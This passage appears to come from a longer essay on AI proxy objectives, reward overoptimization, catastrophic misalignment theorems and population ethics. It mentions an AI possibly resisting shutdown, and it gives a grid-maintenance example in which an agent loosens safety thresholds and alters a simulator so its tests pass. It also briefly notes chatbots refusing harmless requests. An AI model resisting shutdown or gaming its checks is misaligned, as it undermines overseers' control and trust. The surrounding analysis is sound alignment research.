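Designers could tell the robot to leave the omitted attributes as they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in a suitable proxy would then be a gain in true value. But another NeurIPS referee pointed out that keeping things constant is often undesirable. If the proxy omitted the height of a growing tree, the robot would have to keep cutting the tree back. Designers also often omit an attribute because they can't measure it, which makes it hard to check that it has stayed the same.

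A more ambitious proposal is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resources when the attribute changes slightly from its current level. With 4 of happiness and 2 of beauty, for example, a little more spending on beauty adds four times as much value as the same spending on happiness. They prove that the world approaches its best possible state if the robot always trades the least sensitive attribute for the most sensitive one and leaves the others unchanged.

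Neth doubts that anyone could follow this procedure. Different attributes become important at different times, so people would need to measure all of them and how much each contributes to true value. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. The result also relies on Compactness. Using several proxies helps only if they don't all omit the same things.

A weaker result may explain why incomplete principles often work at first. Suppose the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot never reduces an omitted attribute without gaining something in return. Then small increases in the proxy also increase true value. People tend to state principles about whatever seems most urgent, so "reduce suffering" is a natural choice in a world with much easily preventable pain. As the agent prevents that pain, the remaining suffering becomes harder to relieve,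 and the omitted goods become relatively more important. This moral reading is an inference from the theorem, which also requires people to update the proxy before the robot has changed the world too much.

Neth more modestly suggests "chill optimization", in which people let the agent pursue a proxy while things seem to be getting better and stop it when things get worse. They then look for a better proxy and try again. People only need to tell whether true value is rising or falling, not measure it. The method won't necessarily lead to the best world, and it gains nothing if the first proxy does harm from the start.

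It can be hard to tell even whether the agent is making things better or worse. The effects of a policy may take years to appear, or a natural disaster may make things worse while the agent is doing good. Such a delay would do a lot of harm in the happiness-and-beauty world, where the last quarter-unit of happiness lowers true value by 1.75. An AI system might also resist being switched off. Neth notes some evidence of this in language models, though it is unclear how much of their behaviour is role-play. He still thinks this problem is more manageable than finding the right proxy for every situation.

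### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can mention everything that matters and still be unsafe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how closely training would have to match an agent's values to people's to rule out disaster. They call the agent's values *catastrophic* if true value approaches its lowest possible level as optimization gets stronger, whatever the method of optimization.

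Their simplest model has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the agent disagrees with people about no more than a certain proportion of them. Two trains approaching a junction provide an example, with an agent in charge of two switches:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
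| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four outcomes correctly, but it will choose the crash. The same construction works in any finite world where people consider some states better than others and no state perfect. The agent's values are the same as people's, except that the worst state's value is changed to 1. A guarantee that permits even one disagreement therefore does not rule out a catastrophic agent. Even at a junction with 20 switches, which has more than a million settings, one wrong value could be enough to make the agent choose a catastrophe.

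The result is less severe if people regard some states as perfect and give them a value of 1. An agent is then certain to cause a catastrophe only if it also misjudges every perfect state, since otherwise it might choose one of them. If both trains going straight were worth 1.0, such an agent would have to be wrong about at least two of the four outcomes. This would help in ethics if any of a wide range of good outcomes fully satisfied morality, but not if something better is always possible. Even if some outcomes are perfect, an agent that rated both a perfect outcome and a crash at 1.0 might choose the crash.

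In a second model, the world varies continuously, and the agent's values have to be within some tolerance of people's in nearly every state. However small the tolerance and however few the exceptions, some catastrophic proxy meets this condition. It stays close to people's values almost everywhere but assigns a very high value to the worst state and a narrow range of states around it. A high rate of agreement with people's verdicts therefore can't rule out a catastrophic principle.

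A proxy that is close to true value in *every* state does give protection. If it is never off by more than 0.05, the state the agent chooses is at most 0.1 worse than the best state, because its proxy score is at least as high as the best state's and each score is off by at most 0.05. In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of the research, Cross acknowledges that such a condition would exclude the worst proxies, but doubts that anyone could guarantee it, because a tiny local error anywhere would break it.

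#### Getting the trade-offs wrong

A third model returns to attributes, with an agent that prefers more of every attribute people value but may weigh them differently. Cross and colleagues call its values a *tradeoff proxy*. Such an agent ends up in an efficient state, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. But people may regard some efficient states as very bad, and for each such state, some tradeoff proxy leads the agent there.

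In the paper's example, a restaurant's agent cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. On a fixed budget, the restaurant can serve a few excellent meals or many poor ones. Some tradeoff proxies lead the agent to maximize the number of meals and sacrifice satisfaction completely, even though these proxies also reward satisfaction.

How badly the agent does depends on how wrong its weights are. In the happiness-and-beauty world, suppose the agent counts each unit of beauty as some fraction of a unit of happiness, when the two are really equal. Maximizing the weighted sum gives these results:

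| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/20 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0 (omitted) | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight on beauty reduces true value by less than 3%, but cutting it to a twentieth does as much damage as leaving beauty out. In this example, quite large errors in a moral principle's trade-offs could do little harm, but including a value would not protect it if its weight were too small.

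### How likely and how soon

Cross and colleagues emphasize that their results show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They admit that the thin spike is unnatural, and they expect the most natural proxies satisfying a strict condition to be well aligned with people's values. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research plan from Dovetail, the group behind the paper, notes that small changes usually have small effects. It predicts that, of the approximate values AI systems might actually acquire, a non-trivial share would lead to catastrophe and a non-trivial share to good outcomes.

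Estimating the odds requires knowing which proxies training tends to produce. Assuming that simpler proxies are more likely doesn't settle this, because a proxy's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The paper notes that choosing a suitable language can make any particular proxy's probability as high or as low as one likes.

A short moral principle is unlikely to contain an isolated spike, because describing the exception would make it longer. Omission is a more realistic danger, because a principle is kept short by leaving things out. Two examples cited in the informal account come from the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A powerful AI whose goal left out boredom might create an endlessly repetitive future, and one whose goal left out consciousness might create a meaningless one.

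The theorems about subset proxies also don't establish when optimization starts to cause a loss. They describe the result of an agent optimizing as far as it can, with no equivalent of the KL divergence at which Gao and colleagues' curves peaked. An agent might never optimize far enough to cause a loss, or might cause one almost immediately. Neth accepts this limitation but thinks it would be foolish to count on being dead before the harm happens. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimization, for example with *quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best.

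### Broad principles and narrow readings

"Do what is best" seems to leave nothing out, since anything that matters presumably bears on what is best. The theorem about omitted attributes therefore doesn't apply to the principle as worded. But an agent has to score its options somehow, and its score may reflect much less than the principle covers. Neth describes a dilemma in which broad utility functions could capture the full range of human values but nobody can write them down, while narrow ones are usable but omit too much. A broad principle refers to a broad function without specifying it, so in practice the agent will probably pursue something narrower.

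Two of the language-model experiments fit this account. Kundu and colleagues' policy, trained to do what is best for humanity, may have become evasive because the reward model rewarded caution but put too little weight on usefulness. That would explain why adding helpfulness comparisons prevented the evasiveness, though Kundu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical and scientific rubrics are a clearer case because they rewarded completeness at the expense of concision. An answer has limited room, so the two compete much as happiness and beauty do.

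Neth draws a broader conclusion about consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its outcomes. He argues that making decisions by maximizing some measure of good outcomes will often be self-defeating in the long run, because any measure people can actually use is a proxy. His examples include cost-benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The criticism applies to maximizing as a method of making decisions. A consequentialist can accept it, still hold that the best outcome is what ultimately matters, and for that reason decline to maximize any particular measure.

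## How much guidance a principle needs before it can be pursued hard

People decide how much guidance to put into a principle, as well as what it should cover. "Reduce suffering" is two words, while a manual on treating pain may run to a thousand pages. Two mathematical results from 2026 relate the amount of guidance behind a proxy to how hard an agent can usefully optimize it. The first, about choosing among answers, implies that optimization stops helping unless people supply more guidance. The second, about agents that plan, implies that optimization can end in catastrophe. Both results are about proxies in general, so applying them to extracted principles is an inference.

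### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias prove the first result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They imagine a large stock of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each prompt makes only some of these answers relevant. The starting policy chooses among the relevant answers without knowing their rewards, so on average it gets an average answer. However cleverly anyone uses the comparisons, the expected gain over this starting policy is at most

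σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers.
- K is the KL divergence, in nats, that the policy may move from its starting point.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the proportion of answers that are relevant to any one prompt. It roughly measures how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to another.

The formula uses whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, so either too little optimization or too little data can hold the gain down.

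The divergence K limits the gain because a policy must move far to choose exceptional answers reliably. The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K), so quadrupling the divergence only doubles the ceiling.

The limit on data comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a new prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so choosing an answer that wasn't compared is no better on average than not optimizing. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those compared, and the largest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

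The paper also describes a method that comes fairly close to the ceiling. It takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair and picks the best relevant one. With σ = 1 and every answer relevant (p = 1), the results are:

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | Gain from comparing every pair | KL divergence at which the ceiling stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 7.6 |
| 1 million | 5.4 | 3.3 | 14.5 |
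| 1 billion | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.4 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by less than 40%, and doubling it from 3.9 would take about eight trillion comparisons. If only one answer in a hundred is relevant to each prompt, the ceiling for 1,000 comparisons drops to about 2.5.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in line with log(pM). For a moral principle, this would mean that ten times as many relevant verdicts justify choosing actions about ten times rarer. People who had judged a thousand pairs of relevant options could let an agent choose actions as rare as one in two thousand, but would have no reason to expect further benefit from actions as rare as one in a million.

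### What the experiment measured

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, about 8 nats of optimization, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved at any number of draws.

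The predicted formula, growth in proportion to √(log M), accounted for 97–99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were free of noise. For the smallest proxy it accounted for 99.2%, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of diminishing returns, but for the smallest proxy it barely separates the predicted formula from a plain logarithm. The predicted formula's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. When the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, the fit fell to about 95–96%, and the plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. An idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gave similar results to best-of-n.

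Each fit had two adjustable constants, so the experiment tested how the gain grows with data but not whether the ceiling is correct. The researchers added data by adding prompts and kept the number of comparisons per prompt fixed. The results therefore show the benefit of judging more kinds of cases, and a thousand extra verdicts about the same few cases might help much less.

The law describes only the peaks. Aouad and colleagues do not say in their discussion of the results whether the gold reward then fell, as it did in 2022, or levelled off. Their theory implies that the curve can flatten but never fall, at least for an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. With such a proxy, every policy's average proxy reward equals its average gold reward, so raising one raises the other. An answer that nobody has compared gets an average score, so the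 policy has no special reason to choose it.

On this account, the gold reward falls only if the proxy generalizes wrongly from its data, for example by giving a very high score to an answer unlike any in the data. The moral counterpart would be an agent that treats an action as approved because no verdict condemns it. An agent that applies "reduce suffering" literally makes this mistake when it endorses permanent sedation.

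### When pursuing the wrong goal is worse than doing nothing

The ceiling rests on the assumption that an unjudged option is worth about as much as an ordinary one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents for which that assumption is badly wrong. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that produced them. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

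They define catastrophe using two baselines, each of which describes a different kind of ignorance:

- *Contemporary value* is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or about true values. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. For a hospital, this baseline would be the value of the care that staff already provide, with an AI system that contributes nothing.
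- *Primordial value* is the best average true reward from maximizing a goal that contains no information about true values. The agent understands the world but pursues something arbitrary. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

Marklund and colleagues expect contemporary value to be far higher than primordial value, because incompetent behaviour rarely has large effects. They place a safety threshold between the two and call any average performance below it catastrophic.

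The third ingredient is *attainability*, the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about an outcome, averaged over the environments the agent might face. A precisely described outcome usually has low attainability because it depends on circumstances the agent can't control.

For an agent's average performance to reach the safety threshold, its proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about true values:

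(1/a) × [v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

Here a is the highest attainability of any outcome, v is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The part in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b.

Suppose that v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and no outcome has an attainability above one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then about 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits, and dividing it by one in a million gives about 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a plain text file of some 50,000 words. "Reduce suffering" takes up 128 bits as plain text, about 1/18,000 of that amount.

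#### Why the number is so large

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound through a simplified case. To illustrate it, suppose an agent in a hospital will face exactly one of a million equally likely emergencies. Each emergency has its own long list of possible outcomes, and one outcome in a hundred is acceptable. The agent will bring about whichever outcome on the list scores highest.

With no guidance, the outcome it chooses is acceptable 1% of the time. Raising this to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of guidance for each list. The designers don't know which emergency will occur, and in this model nothing they learn about one list helps with another, so they have to supply guidance for all million lists in advance.

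The requirement depends much more on attainability than on how bad the baseline is. Lowering b from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies it by only about 2.4, while lowering attainability to one in a billion multiplies it by a thousand. Nobody has measured attainability for a real agent, and 290 kilobytes is a small file, so the theorem alone does not show that the requirement is too large to meet. Marklund and colleagues think it is too large for a realistic coding agent. As illustrative guesses, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

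One example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could prohibit either trick once they had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a capable agent has too many such tricks for anyone to list beforehand. Someone who added a rule against sedation to "reduce suffering" would face the same problem, because the rule wouldn't cover the next plan.

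### Why one result is so much gloomier

The two papers use similar models, as Aouad and colleagues point out, but differ over what an agent gets when it optimizes without guidance. In Aouad and colleagues' model, it gets an average answer, which the starting policy already produces, so the effort is wasted. In Marklund and colleagues' model, it gets something much worse than the starting point.

Which model fits a moral principle probably depends on what the agent can do. If a chatbot picks among replies it might have written anyway, even a reply unlike any that people have judged is likely to be ordinary. An agent that can reorganize a hospital's staff, drugs and money has many more ways to make the hospital worse than to make it better, because people have already put a great deal of effort into avoiding bad arrangements. The losses from omitted values are one reason to expect the unfamiliar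 outcomes to be bad.

The 2022 experiment can't show which model is right for such an agent. Marklund and colleagues' result is about competence at changing the world, which measurements of written answers don't test.

### The benefit of limited optimization

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. They start with a distribution spread evenly over the best uninformed policies, then let the agent choose a new distribution that maximizes

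λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting distribution.

The number λ represents optimization pressure. When λ is zero, the agent behaves as it did before, and as λ grows it gives more weight to the proxy and less to staying close to its starting behavior. Under the theorem, if people can supply any information, however little, some proxy and some positive λ give an average true reward above contemporary value. The main condition is that some of the starting policies might really be better than others.

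The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus random noise. Raising λ slightly makes the policies that the proxy favours slightly more common. The noise cancels out on average, leaving a small shift towards better policies. At first, true value rises at a rate equal to the fraction of true reward in the proxy times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. If the proxy contains 5% of the true reward, and the policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 per unit of λ. The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement, but it may be too small to notice.

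If the assumptions behind both theorems hold, and no uninformed policy looks better than another in advance, a proxy with too little information can improve outcomes when optimized lightly and cause a catastrophe when optimized without limit. This matches the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves, though the theorems give no formula for what happens between these extremes and don't locate the peak.

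The theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, which need not be "reduce suffering". However, a step in the proof suggests when a given principle would help at first. The initial change in true value equals the average covariance between proxy reward and true value among the starting policies. If "reduce suffering" tends to favour the better of the options that people ordinarily consider, a little optimization should help, even if the principle is disastrous at the extremes. Most familiar moral principles probably meet this modest requirement.

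#### Guidance that arrives later

Marklund and colleagues' information bound covers proxies that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. In the hospital example, if the designers waited until everyone knew which emergency had occurred, they would need to supply guidance about only one list, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits.

Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest that people keep updating the objective. An agent could receive feedback as it acts, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or learn what people want by observing its surroundings. They leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. In experiments with language models, Wolf and colleagues found that refreshing the feedback reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. The hospital calculation also assumes that people can recognize an acceptable outcome from a description and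 will get to judge it before the agent acts.

By this reasoning, the danger comes from combining a short principle with a promise never to revise it.

### Whether moral principles escape the bound by generalizing

The bound on information seems too strong, because it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help us judge the value of any other. On that assumption, learning that it would be terrible to burn down one hospital would be no help in deciding whether to burn down another. People formulate moral principles because what they learn about one case does apply to others.

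Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and offer a second theorem, which sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, while the values of different groups remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that *a* now refers to groups. A group's attainability is the highest probability with which a well-informed agent can bring about an outcome in that group.

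They argue that grouping may not help much. If similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, adding more of them to a group doesn't make the group easier to reach. In the extreme case, where a group's members are either all attainable or all unattainable, a group of one-in-a-million outcomes still has an attainability of one in a million, and the requirement is still 2.3 million bits.

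That extreme case is a poor fit for moral categories. A hospital can give every patient adequate pain relief in many ways, and an agent that lacks one drug can often use another. If some group of outcomes were attainable half the time, the requirement in the worked example would fall below 5 bits, and even a two-word principle could meet it.

A category this broad, though, is unlikely to satisfy the theorem's other assumption, that all its members have the same value. "Every patient has adequate pain relief" covers both a well-run ward and a ward full of permanently sedated people, which are not equally good. Splitting the category until its members are equally good makes each piece harder to attain, which raises the information requirement again. Meeting a lower bound on information also does not make a principle safe, because a proxy may contain plenty of information about the wrong things.

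Assuming independence also means assuming that morality is complex, which moral philosophers disagree about. A proxy can't contain more information about true values than those values contain, so if all of morality were a short formula, a short message could convey it, however low the attainability of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues start from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify, and someone who thinks ethics is fundamentally simple has no reason to accept the independence assumption. They would still need to specify what the words in the formula refer to, for instance whether a fish suffers on a hook and how much.

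Aouad and colleagues' theory has a similar weakness, but there is some evidence about how much it matters. Strictly applied, the theory allows no gain on an answer that nobody has compared. Yet their proxies raised the gold reward on new prompts with newly written answers, so the proxies must have generalized in a way that the assumption of independent rewards rules out. The predicted relationship between data and gain still fitted well. Generalization may therefore change how much each verdict adds to the gain without changing how slowly the gain grows with more verdicts, at least for ordinary chatbot answers.

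### The knowledge behind a short sentence

Comparing the 128 bits in "reduce suffering" with a requirement of 2.3 million bits is also misleading because the bound counts all the information about true values that reaches the proxy, by any route. If a language model applies the principle, what it has learned from human writing about pain, consent and medicine also counts.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* provides a rough way to separate what a principle's wording contributes from what its reader already knows. The paper describes the principles it extracts from comparisons as a "lossy" compression, with no single correct version. In one test, GPT-4o predicted ordinary human preferences between chatbot answers about as well without the principles as with them, so it already had most of the relevant information.

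When all the labels were reversed, the principles had to describe preferences opposite to the usual ones. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with them. The principles clearly supplied information, though a simple instruction to reverse all its usual choices would have scored higher, at about 73%. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles. How much guidance a principle gives therefore depends on the model reading it as well as the wording.

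Measuring a model's share of the information precisely is harder. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose defining the information a language model contains about a task as the difference in length between two programs. The first is the shortest program that reaches a given score on the task, and the second is the shortest that reaches the same score when it can use the model.

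Nobody can calculate these shortest lengths exactly, but the length of any working program sets an upper limit. The researchers tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems, translation and following instructions. On some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes of program and data were enough for strong performance, and adapting a model often took only a few kilobytes. So a brief instruction can achieve a great deal because the model already contains most of what the task requires, though none of the tasks tested was a moral one.

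A model may need more than a short sentence of guidance to use information it already has. Models fresh from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their performance levelled off. Further training reduced this by several orders of magnitude. Similarly, a model might be able to explain why permanent sedation is a terrible way to reduce suffering, while an agent built on it ignores this knowledge because its scoring rule measures only pain. Something similar may have happened with Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, where language models that judged whole answers identified faults that judges using the rubric missed.

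Pretraining could in principle supply far more than 2.3 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters occupies about 512 billion bits. But if attainability were one in a trillion, the requirement would be about 2.3 trillion bits, more than the model could supply even if all of its bits described human values. The bigger problem in practice is probably that people have written a great deal about hospitals and very little about the kinds of world that only a very powerful agent could create. The model is therefore likely to contain the least information about the outcomes for which a hard-optimizing agent would need it most.

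### Principles as goals and as constraints

Everything so far treats a principle as something to maximize. Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives, which judge outcomes, with *deontological* ones, which judge an agent's actions directly, as when an AI system is trained to imitate what people do. Their theorems don't apply to deontological objectives, but that doesn't prove those objectives safe. Judging outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, whereas a system that only imitates people can't be expected to find a cure they don't know.

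Moral philosophers draw a related distinction. *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, contrasts "the unconstrained pursuit of the good" with a concern for *side constraints*, such as keeping promises and treating people fairly, which limit what someone may do even for a good end.

The same moral concern can be a goal or a constraint. If the goal is to minimize how often patients are deceived, the agent should tell one lie whenever that would prevent two others. A constraint against deceiving patients can't justify elaborate plans to change the world, because the agent satisfies it completely by not lying.

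Constraints on actions may also need much less guidance. The worked example required so much because the designers couldn't know which outcomes the agent would be able to bring about, so they had to provide for a million possibilities. An agent can nearly always obey a prohibition, if only by doing nothing, so its designers don't need a long list of alternatives. Doing nothing also preserves contemporary value wherever things would carry on tolerably without the agent. But it doesn't help a patient who is bleeding to death, and a hospital agent that only obeyed prohibitions would be like the chatbots that refused harmless requests.

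A constraint therefore has to be combined with some way of choosing among the permitted actions, and that choice can bring back the original problem. An agent that maximizes the relief of suffering but is forbidden to sedate anyone without consent might frighten patients into consenting. The designers could forbid that too, but they would then be patching the objective one loophole at a time, as with the electricity grid. Constraints probably protect people best when the agent doesn't search very hard for the most extreme action they allow.

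Someone who thinks only outcomes ultimately matter can still have reason to adopt constraints. *Objections to Consequentialism* discusses the standard case of a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. It argues that the killing seems morally reckless, and that stipulating that it is for the best does not remove our aversion to it. An agent with a two-word principle is in a worse position than the surgeon, since it knows less about what makes outcomes good and may be able to affect far more people. On this view, a constraint against killing partly protects against the agent's own mistakes about value.

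*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a constrained method for training language models. The method first looks for the "proxy point", the proxy reward beyond which the gold reward stops improving. It then trains the policy to reach that score while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. Training puts more weight on the score until the policy reaches the target, then more on staying close.

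In ethics, this would mean relieving suffering to some adequate level and otherwise changing as little as possible. It improves on just capping the principle's score, because it favours an ordinary plan over an extreme one when both reach the target. But the researchers found the proxy point by training policies with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, then checking them against a gold model. Nobody could set the level for "reduce suffering" that way, because ethics has no gold model, and the test would involve letting agents pursue the principle until they did harm.

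## Total utilitarianism in extreme cases

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's welfare, or how well each person's life goes. Philosophers have spent decades testing it on extreme cases, so it gives the analogy with reward models a harder test than an improvised principle like "reduce suffering". In these cases the principle looks like a proxy that fails when optimized hard, but philosophers disagree about whether the principle or our judgment of the cases is wrong.

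### Ordinary choices and what they leave open

In everyday choices, total utilitarianism mostly agrees with common judgment. It favours vaccinating children, using anaesthetic, and giving the last hospital bed to the patient who will benefit most. There are exceptions, such as when it favours breaking a promise to do slightly more good elsewhere.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because rival principles give the same verdicts. If two outcomes contain the same number of people, ranking them by total or by average welfare gives the same order, since the total is just the average times the number of people. *Critical-level utilitarianism*, which subtracts a fixed amount, say 5 units, from each person's welfare before adding up, also gives that order, because it subtracts the same amount from both totals.

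Most everyday moral judgments are about people who will exist whatever anyone decides, so collecting more of these judgments could not show which formula is right. The data had the same gap in Gao and colleagues' example of a reward model that kept rewarding length.

The formulas give different results when the number of people varies. In the table, a negative number means a life worse than no life.

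| Choice | Total | Average | Critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help ten patients a lot, or ten others a little | Help a lot | Help a lot | Help a lot |
| 10 billion people at 80, or 100 trillion at 0.01 | 100 trillion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Add to the 10 billion either 1 million people at −50 or 20 million at 2 | 20 million at 2 | 1 million at −50 | 1 million at −50 |

In the last row, adding the tormented people lowers the average to 79.99, while adding the mildly happy ones lowers it to 79.84. The critical-level sum is −55 million for the tormented people and −60 million for the mildly happy ones. Adding the tormented people therefore comes out better on both measures, a result the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

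### The Repugnant Conclusion

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the case in the middle row famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes in his wording, is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

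Total utilitarianism ranks populations by total welfare, so a large enough population with barely positive welfare outranks any smaller, happier one. Ten billion people at welfare 80 have a total of 800 billion. 80 trillion people at 0.01 each have the same total, so any larger population at that level ranks higher. Doubling the happier people's welfare to 160 only raises the number needed to outrank them to just over 160 trillion.

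The principle also implies that a world where billions suffer terribly can be better than the happy world. Suppose 10 billion people live in torment at −100 each and 200 trillion have lives at 0.01 each. The total is −1 trillion plus 2 trillion, or 1 trillion, which is more than the happy world's 800 billion. Philosophers call this implication the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, describes the main task of population ethics as answering its questions without having to accept Parfit's result. Philosophers have in effect treated the rejection of that result as a label that any principle must fit. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that the difficulty affects every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal, not just total utilitarianism.

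### A utility monster and a long shot

The American philosopher Robert Nozick described a different extreme case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more welfare from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. If it gets 1,000 units of welfare from a meal that would give anyone else 1, total utilitarianism implies that it should get every meal. Average utilitarianism implies the same, since the number of people doesn't change. Parfit thought this a weaker objection than his own, because nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than ours, but we can at least imagine more people.

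A third extreme case involves uncertainty. A total utilitarian normally multiplies the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest expected total. This makes them willing to give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, which is called *fanaticism*.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years, then for one that gives a hundred years at slightly worse odds, and so on. Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is below one in a billion trillion.

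Refusing the gamble at some point also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must be this reckless, sometimes turn down an enormous gain to avoid a slight extra risk, or give up *transitivity*, the rule that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting the gamble. Under some of the alternatives, what we should do now could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, which no present choice can affect.

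### The case that the principle is a failing proxy

On one reading, these cases show extremal Goodhart, because total utilitarianism matched moral judgments only while population sizes, capacities for welfare and probabilities stayed within a familiar range. Its errors have no upper limit, since the total has none either.

Scott Alexander's essay "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life" raises a further problem, which is how to measure welfare before adding it up. Happiness is a bundle of properties that usually go together, including positive emotions, satisfaction with life and a sense of meaning. One word covers them all in ordinary cases, but in extreme cases people disagree about who is happier. An agent maximizing total welfare would have to choose a measure, and the choice would matter most when the agent optimized hardest. In one of the essay's examples, the universe is converted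 into nervous tissue in permanent euphoria, which might be the best outcome if the agent counted only pleasure.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a practical version of the argument in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022). He worried that effective altruism tries to maximize something its members can't define or measure and disagree about deeply. He thought the movement mostly avoided the dangers, but he credited this to its members' good judgment and dislike of radicalism, because he didn't think its ideas gave enough guidance. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, he wrote that he had become more worried.

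If Karnofsky is right, total utilitarianism has a good record among humans partly because people have pursued it gently. An AI system that optimized it hard would lack that restraint. The claim about AI is an inference, and neither Karnofsky nor Alexander measures a point at which more optimization begins to do harm.

### The case that the verdict is wrong

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Michael Huemer defends it in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) by comparing three worlds. The figures here are adapted to the example above.

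| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 81, plus 200 trillion others at 0.005 | 1.81 trillion | 0.009 |
| Z | All 200.01 trillion at 0.01 | 2 trillion | 0.01 |

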